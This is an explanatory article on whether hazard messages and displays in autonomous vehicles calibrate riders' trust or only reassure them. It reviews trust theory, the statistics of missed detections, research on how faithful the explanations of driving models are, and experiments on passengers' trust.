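# Whether autonomous vehicles that report detected hazards calibrate riders' trust or only comfort them

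## What the vehicle tells its riders, and when trust is calibrated

An autonomous vehicle's perception system is the sensors and software that detect the objects around it, classify them and track their movement so that the vehicle can steer accordingly. fnnews' *Is this San Francisco?* (2026) describes a car in Seoul with five lidars (scanners that measure distance with laser light), five radars and seven cameras in a kit on the roof, and a safety driver still at the wheel. A robotaxi is a vehicle for hire that drives itself within a set area, usually with no human driver on board. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) reports on one such service.

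Some autonomous vehicles report part of what they detect to their riders, by voice or on a screen. These messages could help riders judge when to rely on the vehicle and when to be wary of it. They could also just make riders feel safe regardless of conditions, while gaps in the perception system remain hidden. Both effects can show up as higher trust on a questionnaire, which makes them hard to tell apart.

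In a hypothetical robotaxi ride, the car slows and a voice announces a pedestrian ahead. A block later, the car changes lanes and the voice reports an illegally parked car. The passenger looks up both times, sees that the report is correct, and goes back to her phone more at ease than before. She now has evidence of two correct detections but none about any object the perception system missed, because an undetected object produces no message.

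### Four kinds of message

A hazard message is a spoken or displayed notice that the vehicle has detected something that affects its driving. The simplest kind is a detection notice, such as "pedestrian ahead", which leaves the passenger to connect the pedestrian with the braking. A reason message, such as "stopping because a cyclist stopped ahead", states the connection. The operator is claiming more with a reason message, because it can be wrong about the cyclist or about why the car stopped.

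A vehicle that reports an "illegally parked car" may seem to understand the street better than it does. The software may have distinguished a parked car from one waiting in traffic and then applied the parking rules for that stretch of kerb, or a designer may have attached the phrase to every stationary car in a driving lane. The passenger hears the same words in either case, so they can't tell from the notice which happened.

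Not all researchers classify explanations the same way. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, a study of simulated rides, divide them into "what" the car is doing and "why". A "what" message describes the car's own action, such as slowing down, so it can be accurate without mentioning anything outside the car. Any hazard usually appears in the "why".

An uncertainty display shows the vehicle's confidence in its perception or in its ability to continue, for instance with a bar that turns amber as rain degrades the camera image. Older research on other kinds of machine offers some support for such displays. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to trust machines and when they should, describes an experiment in which the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was. Participants gave more weight to the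 reliable sources. The review also describes a study in which pilots who knew that a display of predicted aircraft paths was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. The people in both studies had a task to perform with the information, which a passenger mostly does not.

Generic reassurance is a calming message that names no particular object or event, such as "Sit back, everything is under control." The wording is the same in sunshine and fog, so it gives the passenger no way to tell a good situation from a bad one. It may still raise her trust. Lee and See found that trust in websites often depends on surface features, such as cool colours or a balanced layout, with no obvious link to what the system can do.

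The same sentence can work in two of these ways at once. When a car says "Pedestrian ahead" in a warm, unhurried voice, the passenger hears both the information and the tone, and the tone would be just as warm if the information were wrong. Lee and See warn that speech may lead people to attribute human characteristics to a machine and so expect it to do things it cannot. An experiment that compares a talking car with a silent one therefore cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the information, unless another group hears the same voice without the information.

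### Drivers who must take over and passengers who cannot

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a reference document from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the driving. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout, because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under the conditions its maker designed it for. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4 the system does the same driving and also deals with its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, which the document calls a minimal risk condition. Nobody on board has to do anything. Driverless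 robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

Anyone in a Level 4 car is a passenger while its automation is engaged, even in the driver's seat. SAE International gives the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, whose user drives to the motorway, becomes a passenger on it, and drives again after the exit. Hazard messages don't change a car's level, however fluent they are. A system that only warns a driver about hazards falls outside SAE's taxonomy because it takes over none of the driving and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

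People in different roles need different information. Suppose that in the scene above the voice announces the pedestrian but not a cyclist coming up on the right. A Level 2 driver must watch the road, and she can brake if she notices that the cyclist is missing from the screen. A good display lets her spot such a gap within a second or two. A Level 3 user, who may have been reading, needs early warning that the system is near its limits and enough information about the road to take over. A robotaxi passenger may also notice that the cyclist is missing but has no brake pedal.

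The rider can still make slower decisions. She can choose whether to ride at all, and whether to ride in heavy rain or only in clear weather. SAE International places the choice of destination and of when to travel outside the driving task, so automating that task leaves those choices to people. Once the ride has begun, she can ask for a stop, call the operator's support staff, or get out when the car has stopped somewhere safe. Under the SAE standard, a Level 4 system moves to a minimal risk condition when a user asks for one, although it may delay a request to disengage altogether.

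Most of these decisions depend on what the car can do in a given type of situation. Whether to book a ride in the rain depends on how much worse the car detects pedestrians in rain, which two correct notices on a dry evening don't show. Asking for a stop is the exception, because a message about the current moment could change what the passenger does in time to matter.

The distinction also affects how far the research applies to passengers. Most direct tests of calibration have studied drivers, whose reliance is easy to observe from whether they take the wheel. These results may show that people can learn from a display, but passengers may not learn the same thing because they have less reason to pay attention and fewer ways to respond.

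### Trust, reliance and comfort

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a robotaxi passenger means staying in the car, letting it continue, or booking another ride. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A passenger who distrusts the car may stay in it because it is midnight and no other taxi is available.

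Comfort is how at ease a rider feels, and it can differ from her judgment of the car's driving. She may be tense throughout a ride even if she would rate the driving as excellent. Kaufman and colleagues asked their participants separately about comfort in relying on the car, preference for taking control and confidence in its driving ability. All three measures are self-reports, so they don't record what a person does in a moving vehicle.

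Trust is calibrated when it matches what the vehicle can do. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) write that trust should ideally correspond exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See give examples of both from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them.

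A person's trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A passenger whose trust hardly changes between a dry boulevard at noon and a flooded junction at night has poor resolution, and she will make the same decision in both places. Trust can also be more or less specific. A passenger may trust one function, such as pedestrian detection, or the car as a whole, and her trust may or may not follow moment-to-moment changes in the car's capability. People can develop specific trust under the right conditions. In experiments on automatic controllers, where operators could observe each controller separately, a fault in one lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. A robotaxi passenger feels only the car as a whole braking and turning, and a hazard message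 may be her only view of any single function.

The rider also brings a good deal of trust or distrust into the car. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, examined 127 studies and found three layers of variation in trust. Zhang et al., who apply the model to autonomous vehicles, describe dispositional trust as a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which culture, age and gender influence. Situational trust depends on the context, such as the weather or how late the passenger is running. Learned trust comes from evaluating the system itself. Hazard messages should mainly affect learned trust. But a trusting temperament or an empty road can also raise trust ratings, so a study has to compare similar riders in similar traffic to isolate the messages' effect.

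According to Valentine's *Designing for Calibrated Trust* (2020), Hoff and Bashir advise designers who want to promote *greater* trust to make the system more humanlike and more polite. To promote *appropriate* trust, they recommend giving people accurate, continuing feedback about how reliable the system is and what affects its reliability. Lee and See write, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

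### A test that separates soothing from calibrating

Whether a set of messages calibrates riders' trust or only comforts them is an empirical question. The invented ratings below show what an answer would look like. Passengers rate their trust from 1 to 7, once in situations the car handles well and once in situations it handles badly.

| | Car does well | Car does badly | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
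| No messages | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Messages that only soothe | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Messages that calibrate | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

The gap between the first two columns is a simple measure of resolution. Soothing messages raise trust by one point everywhere, so the gap stays at 1. Calibrating messages raise trust by one point where it is warranted and lower it by one point where it is not, so the gap grows to 3.

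Suppose a researcher tests only situations that the car handles well, which is easy to do with a good car or a well-made video. Trust then rises from 5 to 6 under both kinds of message. Adding a few hard situations and averaging over all the situations hardly helps to tell the two kinds apart. If the car does well in a share *p* of situations, soothing messages raise average trust by 1, whatever *p* is, while calibrating messages raise it by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. When *p* is 95 per cent, calibrating messages raise trust by 0.9, which no ordinary study could distinguish from 1. When *p* is 50 per cent, as in the table, the increase is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the calibrating messages had failed and the soothing ones had worked.

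A study can tell them apart by testing a capable and a less capable vehicle, each with messages on and off. The researcher subtracts the effect of the messages in the less capable car from their effect in the capable one. The result is (6 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 0 for the soothing messages and (6 − 5) − (3 − 4) = 2 for the calibrating ones. The silent conditions are essential because a less capable car may brake late or hesitate at junctions, and passengers will rate it lower for that even without messages. The gap of 1 in the first row represents what they can learn from the ride alone.

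The less capable car must also give the messages its own perception system would produce, including the omissions. If the experimenter scripts the same flawless notices for both cars, passengers can't use them to tell the cars apart, and the study will find that the notices only comfort, even if a real system's notices might have calibrated trust. Kraus et al. ran an experiment with roughly this crossed design in a driving simulator, varying how transparent the system was and whether it malfunctioned. Kaufman and colleagues kept the driving identical and lawful in every version of a scene and changed only the explanations. That is the right way to isolate the effect of a wrong explanation, but it cannot show whether passengers can tell a capable car from a poor one, because they never rode in a poor one.

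A wider gap does not by itself prove that trust is calibrated. Suppose the messages produced ratings of 7 and 5. The gap would have grown from 1 to 2, but trust would also have risen in the situations that the car handles badly. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the gap widens and whether trust moves towards the car's real capability in each column. The second is hard to check on a seven-point scale, since nobody can say which rating a given car deserves. A researcher could instead ask passengers for a probability, such as the chance that the car will get through the next junction without a hard stop, and compare their answers with how often it does. Behaviour is also a useful check, because the messages could lower passengers' reported trust in the poor car without making them ask for a stop more often or book it less readily.

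Comfort still has value. When the vehicle is in fact safe, a passenger who relaxes has a better ride than one who grips the door handle, and she may be less likely to give up a safe service for a more dangerous way home. In the first column of the table, soothing messages do as much good as calibrating ones. They do harm in the second column, where trust rises from 4 to 5 when it should have fallen. How serious that is depends on how often the car performs badly and what the passenger could have done about it. She could probably have done very little in the middle of a junction, but she has more control over whether to book the next ride when it is raining.

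## What a report of detected hazards can and cannot reveal

In the common modular design, an autonomous vehicle's software works in stages, and each stage can fail in its own way. The perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Most hazard messages draw on the list of objects, so they can be correct while prediction, planning or control is failing.

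### Faults along the chain

| Fault | Example | What the message shows | What could give the fault away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | The perception system does not detect a cyclist on the right | Nothing | The passenger sees the cyclist herself |
| Misclassification | It labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist | "Cyclist" | A look at the street |
| Wrong prediction | The software predicts that a pedestrian will wait, and he steps out | "Pedestrian", correctly | Late or hard braking |
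| Bad plan | The planner picks too short a gap in oncoming traffic | The oncoming cars, correctly | The manoeuvre itself |

A misclassification is the easiest of these for a passenger to catch, because she can compare the wrong word or icon with the street. She will find it harder to tell whether the error matters. If the software mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist, it may predict that they will cross the road much faster, but mistaking a van for a lorry probably won't change how the car drives.

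A wrong prediction or a bad plan does not change the report of detected hazards. If the car predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the screen still shows him with the right label up to the moment he steps off and the car brakes. Some displays also draw the car's intended path, and a passenger may notice that it runs uncomfortably close to something. But even a driver has difficulty judging from a line on a screen whether a gap in traffic is long enough.

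A passenger gets no message when the system misses a hazard or when there is no hazard to detect. Suppose a cyclist is approaching on the right at 5 of every 100 junctions. A perception system that misses 1 cyclist in 100 will produce no message at about 95 of those junctions, and one that misses 1 in 5 will produce none at 96. The passenger can't tell the two systems apart from their messages unless she knows how many cyclists there were, which she hoped to learn from the messages.

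The opposite error, a report of something that isn't there, is much easier to notice. The car brakes, the voice announces a stopped vehicle, and the road ahead is empty. Engineers measure the two errors separately, using precision, the share of reports that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. A passenger who checks each message against the road is measuring precision. To measure recall, she has to spot hazards herself, then see whether the car reports them.

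A missing report is ambiguous. Riders would not tolerate a voice that announced every parked car, so designers leave out most of what the perception system detects. If the voice doesn't mention a cyclist, the car may have missed the cyclist, or it may have detected one who doesn't affect its path. A screen that draws every detected object removes some of this doubt. It can also reveal partial failures, such as when an icon flickers or appears well after the passenger has seen the person it represents.

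### What thirty correct reports establish

Suppose a passenger spots 30 hazards through the window over a few rides, and the car reports every one. If the car misses each hazard independently with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.095. A car with a higher miss rate would produce a perfect record less than one time in twenty, so 9.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* successes and no failures, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 30 hazards it gives 10 per cent.

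Her 30 checks rule out little more than a car that misses one pedestrian or cyclist in ten, which would be terrible. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 checked hazards without a miss. At ten hazards a ride, that is 3,000 rides, or two a day for four years. The operator would presumably update the software many times over that period, making the early rides weaker evidence about the current version.

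The same formula gives the chance that 30 checks will turn up at least one miss:

| True miss rate | Chance of seeing at least one miss in 30 checks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

A rider who pays attention for a few rides will therefore notice a common fault, but almost certainly not a rare one. The bottom row also shows why she can learn more from one failure than from 30 successes. If she sees a miss, and is sure it was one, she has good reason to doubt that the rate is anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

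A rider learns less from real rides than this calculation suggests. If 25 of the 30 hazards came on dry days and 5 in rain, the upper bound for rain alone is 45 per cent, and rain may be the case she needs to decide about. She also notices only the conspicuous hazards. She and the cameras may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes beside an unlit road, and her count then leaves him out. An operator that has checked a million hazards against recordings can measure rare faults far better than she can, so she depends on what the operator or a regulator publishes about them.

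### Trust in the moment and trust in general

A single message is still useful. If a child is standing between two parked cars and a small figure appears at that spot on the screen, the passenger will think the car has detected that child, and she is very probably right. Before the figure appeared, she had to allow for a miss, and its likelihood depended on how often this car misses children between parked cars. Now she can nearly rule out a miss for this child without knowing that rate. The car could still predict the child's movements wrongly or plan a bad response.

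The passenger has learned almost nothing about whether the car will detect the next child. If this was the thirty-first correct report in a row, it lowered her upper bound on the car's failure rate only from 9.5 to 9.2 per cent. A message can thus justify trust in the moment without justifying trust in general, and a passenger who relaxes only about this child has calibrated her trust quite well. She makes a mistake if she stays relaxed on the next street, where there may be a child the screen doesn't show. If she happens to notice that child, the blank screen is a good reason to worry, and she may have enough time to ask for a stop.

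But her reasoning about the first child rests on the unstated assumption that the planner uses the detection she sees on the screen.

### Where the words come from

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects the process that produced a decision. A hazard message can be faithful without being accurate about the street, and vice versa. Which of these properties it has depends largely on how the designers produce it.

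The simplest method is a template, a fixed sentence with a blank, such as "stopping for a …". The message is faithful if the planner records which object made it slow down and the software fills the blank from that record. A cruder rule might insert the nearest detected object whenever the car brakes. The car could then brake for a phantom obstacle while a pedestrian was walking along the pavement, and tell the passenger that it had stopped for the pedestrian.

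A display based on the perception output accurately shows what the car detected, but not how the planner used it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian by the crossing and a parked vehicle on the right. A screen could show all three in the same style, even though the light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would have an effect only on stepping into the road, and the parked vehicle has no plausible effect.

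A separate language model can also describe the scene from the camera images. It may share nothing with the driving software except the cameras, so its description could include a child whom the perception system had missed. The message would then conceal the miss, because the passenger would conclude that the car had detected the child.

Some newer cars have no clear chain of steps to report on, because an end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a path within a single trained system that need not contain a list of objects. A vision-language-action model is one such network that also generates a sentence or more of reasoning before it produces the path. Researchers have to test whether the path depends on that text, although it looks like the ideal reason message because it comes from the same network that drives.

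### A planner that decides through named concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) instead made the explanation part of the decision in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, published the paper in *Nature* in September 2026. They started with a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. Its final layer scores 146 candidate paths at a time by how closely each resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the highest-scoring path.

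The researchers replaced that final layer with two new ones. The first assigns probabilities to eight or ten concepts with plain names, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the paths using only those probabilities, so the choice of path depends on the concepts shown on the dashboard. They called the design the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. In simulation, its driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

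In one of three surprises on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again. For this concept, the team had used a simpler version of CW-Net that runs beside the scoring layer without feeding into it, so the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't apply. The driver's test does support the dashboard's explanation, though.

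At another spot the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. A passenger who heard "stopping for a stopped vehicle" on that empty track would have called the message false, although it accurately described what the planner was doing.

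The third case bears most directly on hazard messages. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. Over time the driver noticed this, grew more cautious and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner did not take cyclists as an input. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* places the fault in detection rather than planning, and so misses the main point. An ordinary screen that drew on the perception output would have shown the cyclist, correctly labelled, as the car stopped. A passenger would have had good reason to think the car was stopping because it had seen the cyclist, and though she would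 have been right to expect a stop, she would have misjudged how close the planner had come to a collision.

Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so the case doesn't show how often a working robotaxi has such a fault. It does prove that a real car can detect a hazard but fail to use that information.

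Kenny and colleagues then showed replays of the three scenes to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the concepts, participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the scene changed. Eight of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others understood the reason better afterward, and those who did also tended to predict better. In a second study, 99 people watched clips from public roads in Las Vegas, some with the concepts and some with readings of speed and steering. In surprising clips, the concepts helped people identify what the car had perceived (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted (1.00) and what it would do next (0.61). In unsurprising clips, the researchers found no significant difference.

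These effects on understanding are large, but the researchers did not measure trust, and the participants were watching videos. In the Las Vegas clips, a human was driving while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concepts on the screen had not caused the manoeuvres that participants had to explain. The smallest of the three gains was in prediction, which is closest to calibration because a person who can foresee the car's mistakes knows when to be wary of it.

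The concepts were also often wrong. On data held back from training, average recall was 77 per cent and average precision 23 per cent, so concepts appeared wrongly much more often than they were missed. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept is useful because it may reveal what the planner cannot distinguish. That is convincing for an engineer, or for a safety driver who can repeat a manoeuvre without the cone, but a passenger goes through each junction only once and can't make that comparison. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds, from the researchers' project page, that even the drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

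### Driving models that write their own reasons

With vision-language-action models, researchers can check whether the path matches the text and whether it depends on the text. The answers can differ.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined whether explanations matched paths in 150 pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, and 43 of those relied on something the camera images did not support. In one, a vehicle described as directly ahead was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving, but they do show that reliability varied by manoeuvre. Explanations about following the vehicle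 ahead were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, and explanations about changing lanes in 16 of 42.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's driving path depends on its stated reasoning by rewriting the text before the model produced the path. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift from blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, such changes averaged about 3 per cent of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler averaged about 16 per cent. The path in those two models depended on having ordinary text in place, but what the text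 said made little difference.

The ranking reversed when the models were compared on how well their words matched their paths. AutoVLA's text committed to left or right in 202 scenes from one dataset, and its path ended on the stated side in 187 of them. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes from another dataset, about as often as expected by chance. The Alpamayo figure may understate the match, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and a car following a bend can appear to be changing lanes, as Yu and colleagues point out. AutoVLA's high score may partly reflect the driving instruction it receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn.

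*VLADriveBench* (2026) found the same reversal between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's reasoning matched its actions well but did not influence them, while Alpamayo's matched poorly but did influence them. A passenger can observe only how well the reasoning matches the actions, so she would find ORION more convincing.

The design of the Alpamayo models helps explain how their text and the path they generate can diverge. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the part that generates the path reads the internal state the network builds up while processing the images and writing the text, with no separate interface to the reasoning part. Information from the cameras can therefore reach the path without passing through the text.

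Training a model to drive better doesn't reliably improve its explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after a round of training that rewarded good results. The paths often improved while the explanations stayed the same or got worse. A model rewarded for coherent explanations that fitted the scene scored 4 per cent higher on the researchers' measure of faithfulness than one rewarded for agreement between words and actions, and 18 per cent higher than one rewarded only for accurate paths. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models and found no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it planned a path.

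Two results suggest that the explanations carry some information. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, the new text no longer treated that object as present. A named object may therefore be fair evidence that the network has registered it, even if the stated manoeuvre is unreliable. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an earlier Alpamayo model on 1,996 scenes with corrupted sensor data and found 5.3 times as much path error when the corruption changed the explanation as when it did not. Onboard software could use this as a warning, for instance by generating several explanations for the same scene and checking whether they agree. The passenger hears only one explanation and can't make that comparison.

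## Experiments with accurate messages

Most experiments on hazard messages use accurate ones. For example, a simulated car slows for a lorry, a voice announces the lorry, and the rider rates how much she trusts the car. Compared with a silent car, accurate messages raised trust in some experiments and left it about the same in others, depending on what the message said, when it came and whether people heard it or had to look at it.

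### The car's action or its reason

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo et al. tested messages on people driving a simulated semi-autonomous car. They separated "how" messages, which state what the car is doing, from "why" messages, which state its reason. Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, gives "The car is stopping" and "Obstacle ahead" as examples. (Kaufman and colleagues call the "how" message a "what" message.) Every message came before the car acted. Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who’s talking now* (2019), summarise the results relative to a car that gave no explanation:

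| Message | Drivers' feelings | Acceptance of the car | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How" only | No effect listed | Lower | Least safe |
| "Why" only | Most positive | Higher | No effect listed |
| Both | Less positive | Higher | Safest |

The top row shows that a true message can be worse than no message. A driver who hears only that the car is stopping knows that something is wrong but not what, and she may spend the next second looking for the cause. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the improvement when the message also gave the reason.

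Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but enjoyed it less. That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone who shares the driving. A robotaxi passenger doesn't drive, so hearing both messages would make her ride less pleasant without making it safer, and the case for giving only the reason is stronger for her than for a driver.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trust. Du and colleagues list no trust result for it in their summary, and elsewhere in the paper they cite it once among studies in which explanations did not help and once among studies in which explanations raised trust.

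Three later studies of drivers suggested that timing might explain such mixed results. As Du and colleagues report, Koo et al. (2016) found that alerting drivers before the car acted lowered their anxiety and raised their alertness and sense of control. Forster et al. (2017) found that drivers gave higher trust ratings to an interface that announced the car's next action aloud. Körber et al. (2018) explained a request to take over only after the car had made it. Drivers understood the request better but did not trust the car significantly more.

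### Seven seconds before, or one second after

Du and colleagues tested timing directly with passengers. Their 32 participants sat at the wheel of a Nissan Versa in a fixed simulator, but the simulated car was at Level 4 and nobody had to take over. Each participant went on four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events, such as an approaching police car or a change of route.

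On one drive the car was silent. On another, a neutral male voice gave a reason, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down," seven seconds before the car acted. On a third, the voice spoke within a second after the action, saying "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the fourth, it gave the reason in advance and asked the passenger to approve or refuse the action.

Participants then rated the car from 1 to 7 on six aspects of trust, including competence, predictability and reliability. They trusted it more when it gave its reason before acting than when it stayed silent (*p* = 0.013), explained afterwards (*p* = 0.018) or asked for permission (*p* = 0.04). The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. The reported statistics imply that the type of drive accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation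 in trust that remained after removing stable differences between people.

The researchers averaged the early and late explanations together and found no significant difference from silence (*p* = 0.482). Explanations given a second too late seem to have done little for trust.

The messages had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload. Anxiety averaged only 2.59 out of 7 across all the drives, so there was little to reduce, but the result still counts against the idea that messages raise trust only by calming people. One of the six trust items was predictability, and a car that announces an action and then carries it out really is more predictable. Some of the extra trust may reflect passengers knowing what the car would do.

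Participants rated their trust lower when the car asked permission than when it gave reasons early, but when they ranked all four drives by trust, they placed these two about equally, above the silent drive and the one with late explanations. They also judged the car that asked permission to be less intelligent (*p* = 0.041). One of its three questions, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", revealed a difficulty that a more confident-sounding car would not have mentioned.

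The comparison is flawed, however, because each type of drive had its own set of events. The early explanations came with an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones came with a police car on the shoulder, a truck that had stopped abruptly and a road hazard. A passenger may trust a car less after an abrupt stop ahead, regardless of when the car explains it. Du and colleagues varied the order of the events, but that doesn't separate the effect of an event from the effect of the message that always went with it.

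Seven seconds is also a long time in traffic, enough for a car at 50 km/h to cover almost 100 metres. The car can easily give that much notice of a new route, and often of a lorry blocking the lane, but perhaps only one or two seconds' notice of a child who runs out between parked cars. A real car could therefore give its most persuasive messages only about the easier events. It could explain the sudden ones, which worry passengers more, only late or not at all.

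### Drawing what the car detects

A screen or windscreen display avoids part of the timing problem because it can show objects continuously, before the car needs to respond to them. Mark Colley, Enrico Rukzio and colleagues have tested such displays for years, with designs that follow the stages of the driving software. For detection, they colour the scene by type of object, a technique called semantic segmentation. For prediction, they place a symbol by each pedestrian to show their predicted action, or draw the predicted paths of other vehicles. For planning, they draw the car's planned path.

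The prediction displays could reveal an error that a plain list of detected objects would not. If the symbol shows that the car expects a pedestrian to wait, but the passenger sees him stepping off the kerb, she learns about the error before the car brakes.

The effects on trust have been mixed. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, summarise the group's earlier results. In a 2021 study, colouring the scene improved people's situational awareness but changed neither their trust nor their mental workload. In a 2022 study that compared several displays and combinations, showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users raised workload.

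Trust rose when the display showed the car's planned path, which told people the least about their surroundings, but not when it showed a coloured scene of what the car had recognised. Du and colleagues also found that passengers gained trust when they knew the car's next move in advance.

Better awareness with no change in trust is harder to interpret. It might be a good result, since a person can learn what the car recognises without concluding that it is a better car. The messages may also have reassured some people and alarmed others, leaving average trust unchanged. Or people may have noticed more and drawn no conclusion from it.

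The 2026 study followed 74 people in the United States over three days. They used their own computers to ride as passengers in a virtual Level 4 car whose windscreen could display overlays. Sixteen settings controlled which overlays appeared and how large and transparent they were. One group saw no overlays, another saw a design averaged from eight experts' choices, and a third designed their own. For the other three groups, an optimisation program proposed a design, collected riders' ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort and appearance, and used the ratings to choose the next design.

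After the first day, the researchers randomly divided everyone who had overlays. For half, the program adjusted the design once a day in response to their ratings. The other half kept the design they had. Ratings in the adjusted group moved like this:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

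Across the three days, people in the adjusted group trusted the car more than those with fixed designs (*p* < 0.001), and the difference accounted for about a quarter of the relevant variation. But the two groups were treated differently only from the second day, so if the adjustments had an effect, the gap between the groups should widen after the first day. The gap in perceived safety widened significantly, but the gap in trust did not, and some of it may have been there by chance from the start.

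People may also like a display more because someone keeps asking their opinion of it. In a subsample of about 15 participants, those whose display kept being adjusted felt much more strongly that the design was theirs (6.0 out of 7, against 3.8 for the others).

The larger difficulty is that the program searched for designs that people would rate highly, and trust was one of the ratings. Such a search will select the overlay that scores best, whether it informs passengers or merely pleases them. Over the three days, only the size, transparency and choice of the overlays changed, and the virtual car's driving did not improve.

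### Tones, voices and screens

In a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle "Intentions"*, Basantis (2019) compared sounds with screens in a real car. Thirty-seven people aged 25 to 38 rode in the back of a Cadillac SRX on a closed test road, with nobody in the driver's seat. A researcher who posed as another participant sat in front with a hidden brake. The car had no working perception system and followed a programmed route. The researchers scripted the messages to match what was on the road so that riders would believe the car was detecting things itself.

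Eight people heard tones when the car started, slowed or met a hazard. Eight saw a screen that showed the planned path, pedestrians and traffic cones. Six had both, and fifteen had neither.

In the simpler of two analyses, riders who heard tones trusted the car more (*p* = 0.002), felt safer (*p* = 0.0005) and felt more comfortable (*p* = 0.004) than riders who had the screen. The screen group gave the lowest ratings, below those of people who got no messages. However, this analysis treated every rating as independent, although each person gave several. In a second model, which accounted for this, the type of display had no significant effect. The evidence for an advantage of tones is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from one small study.

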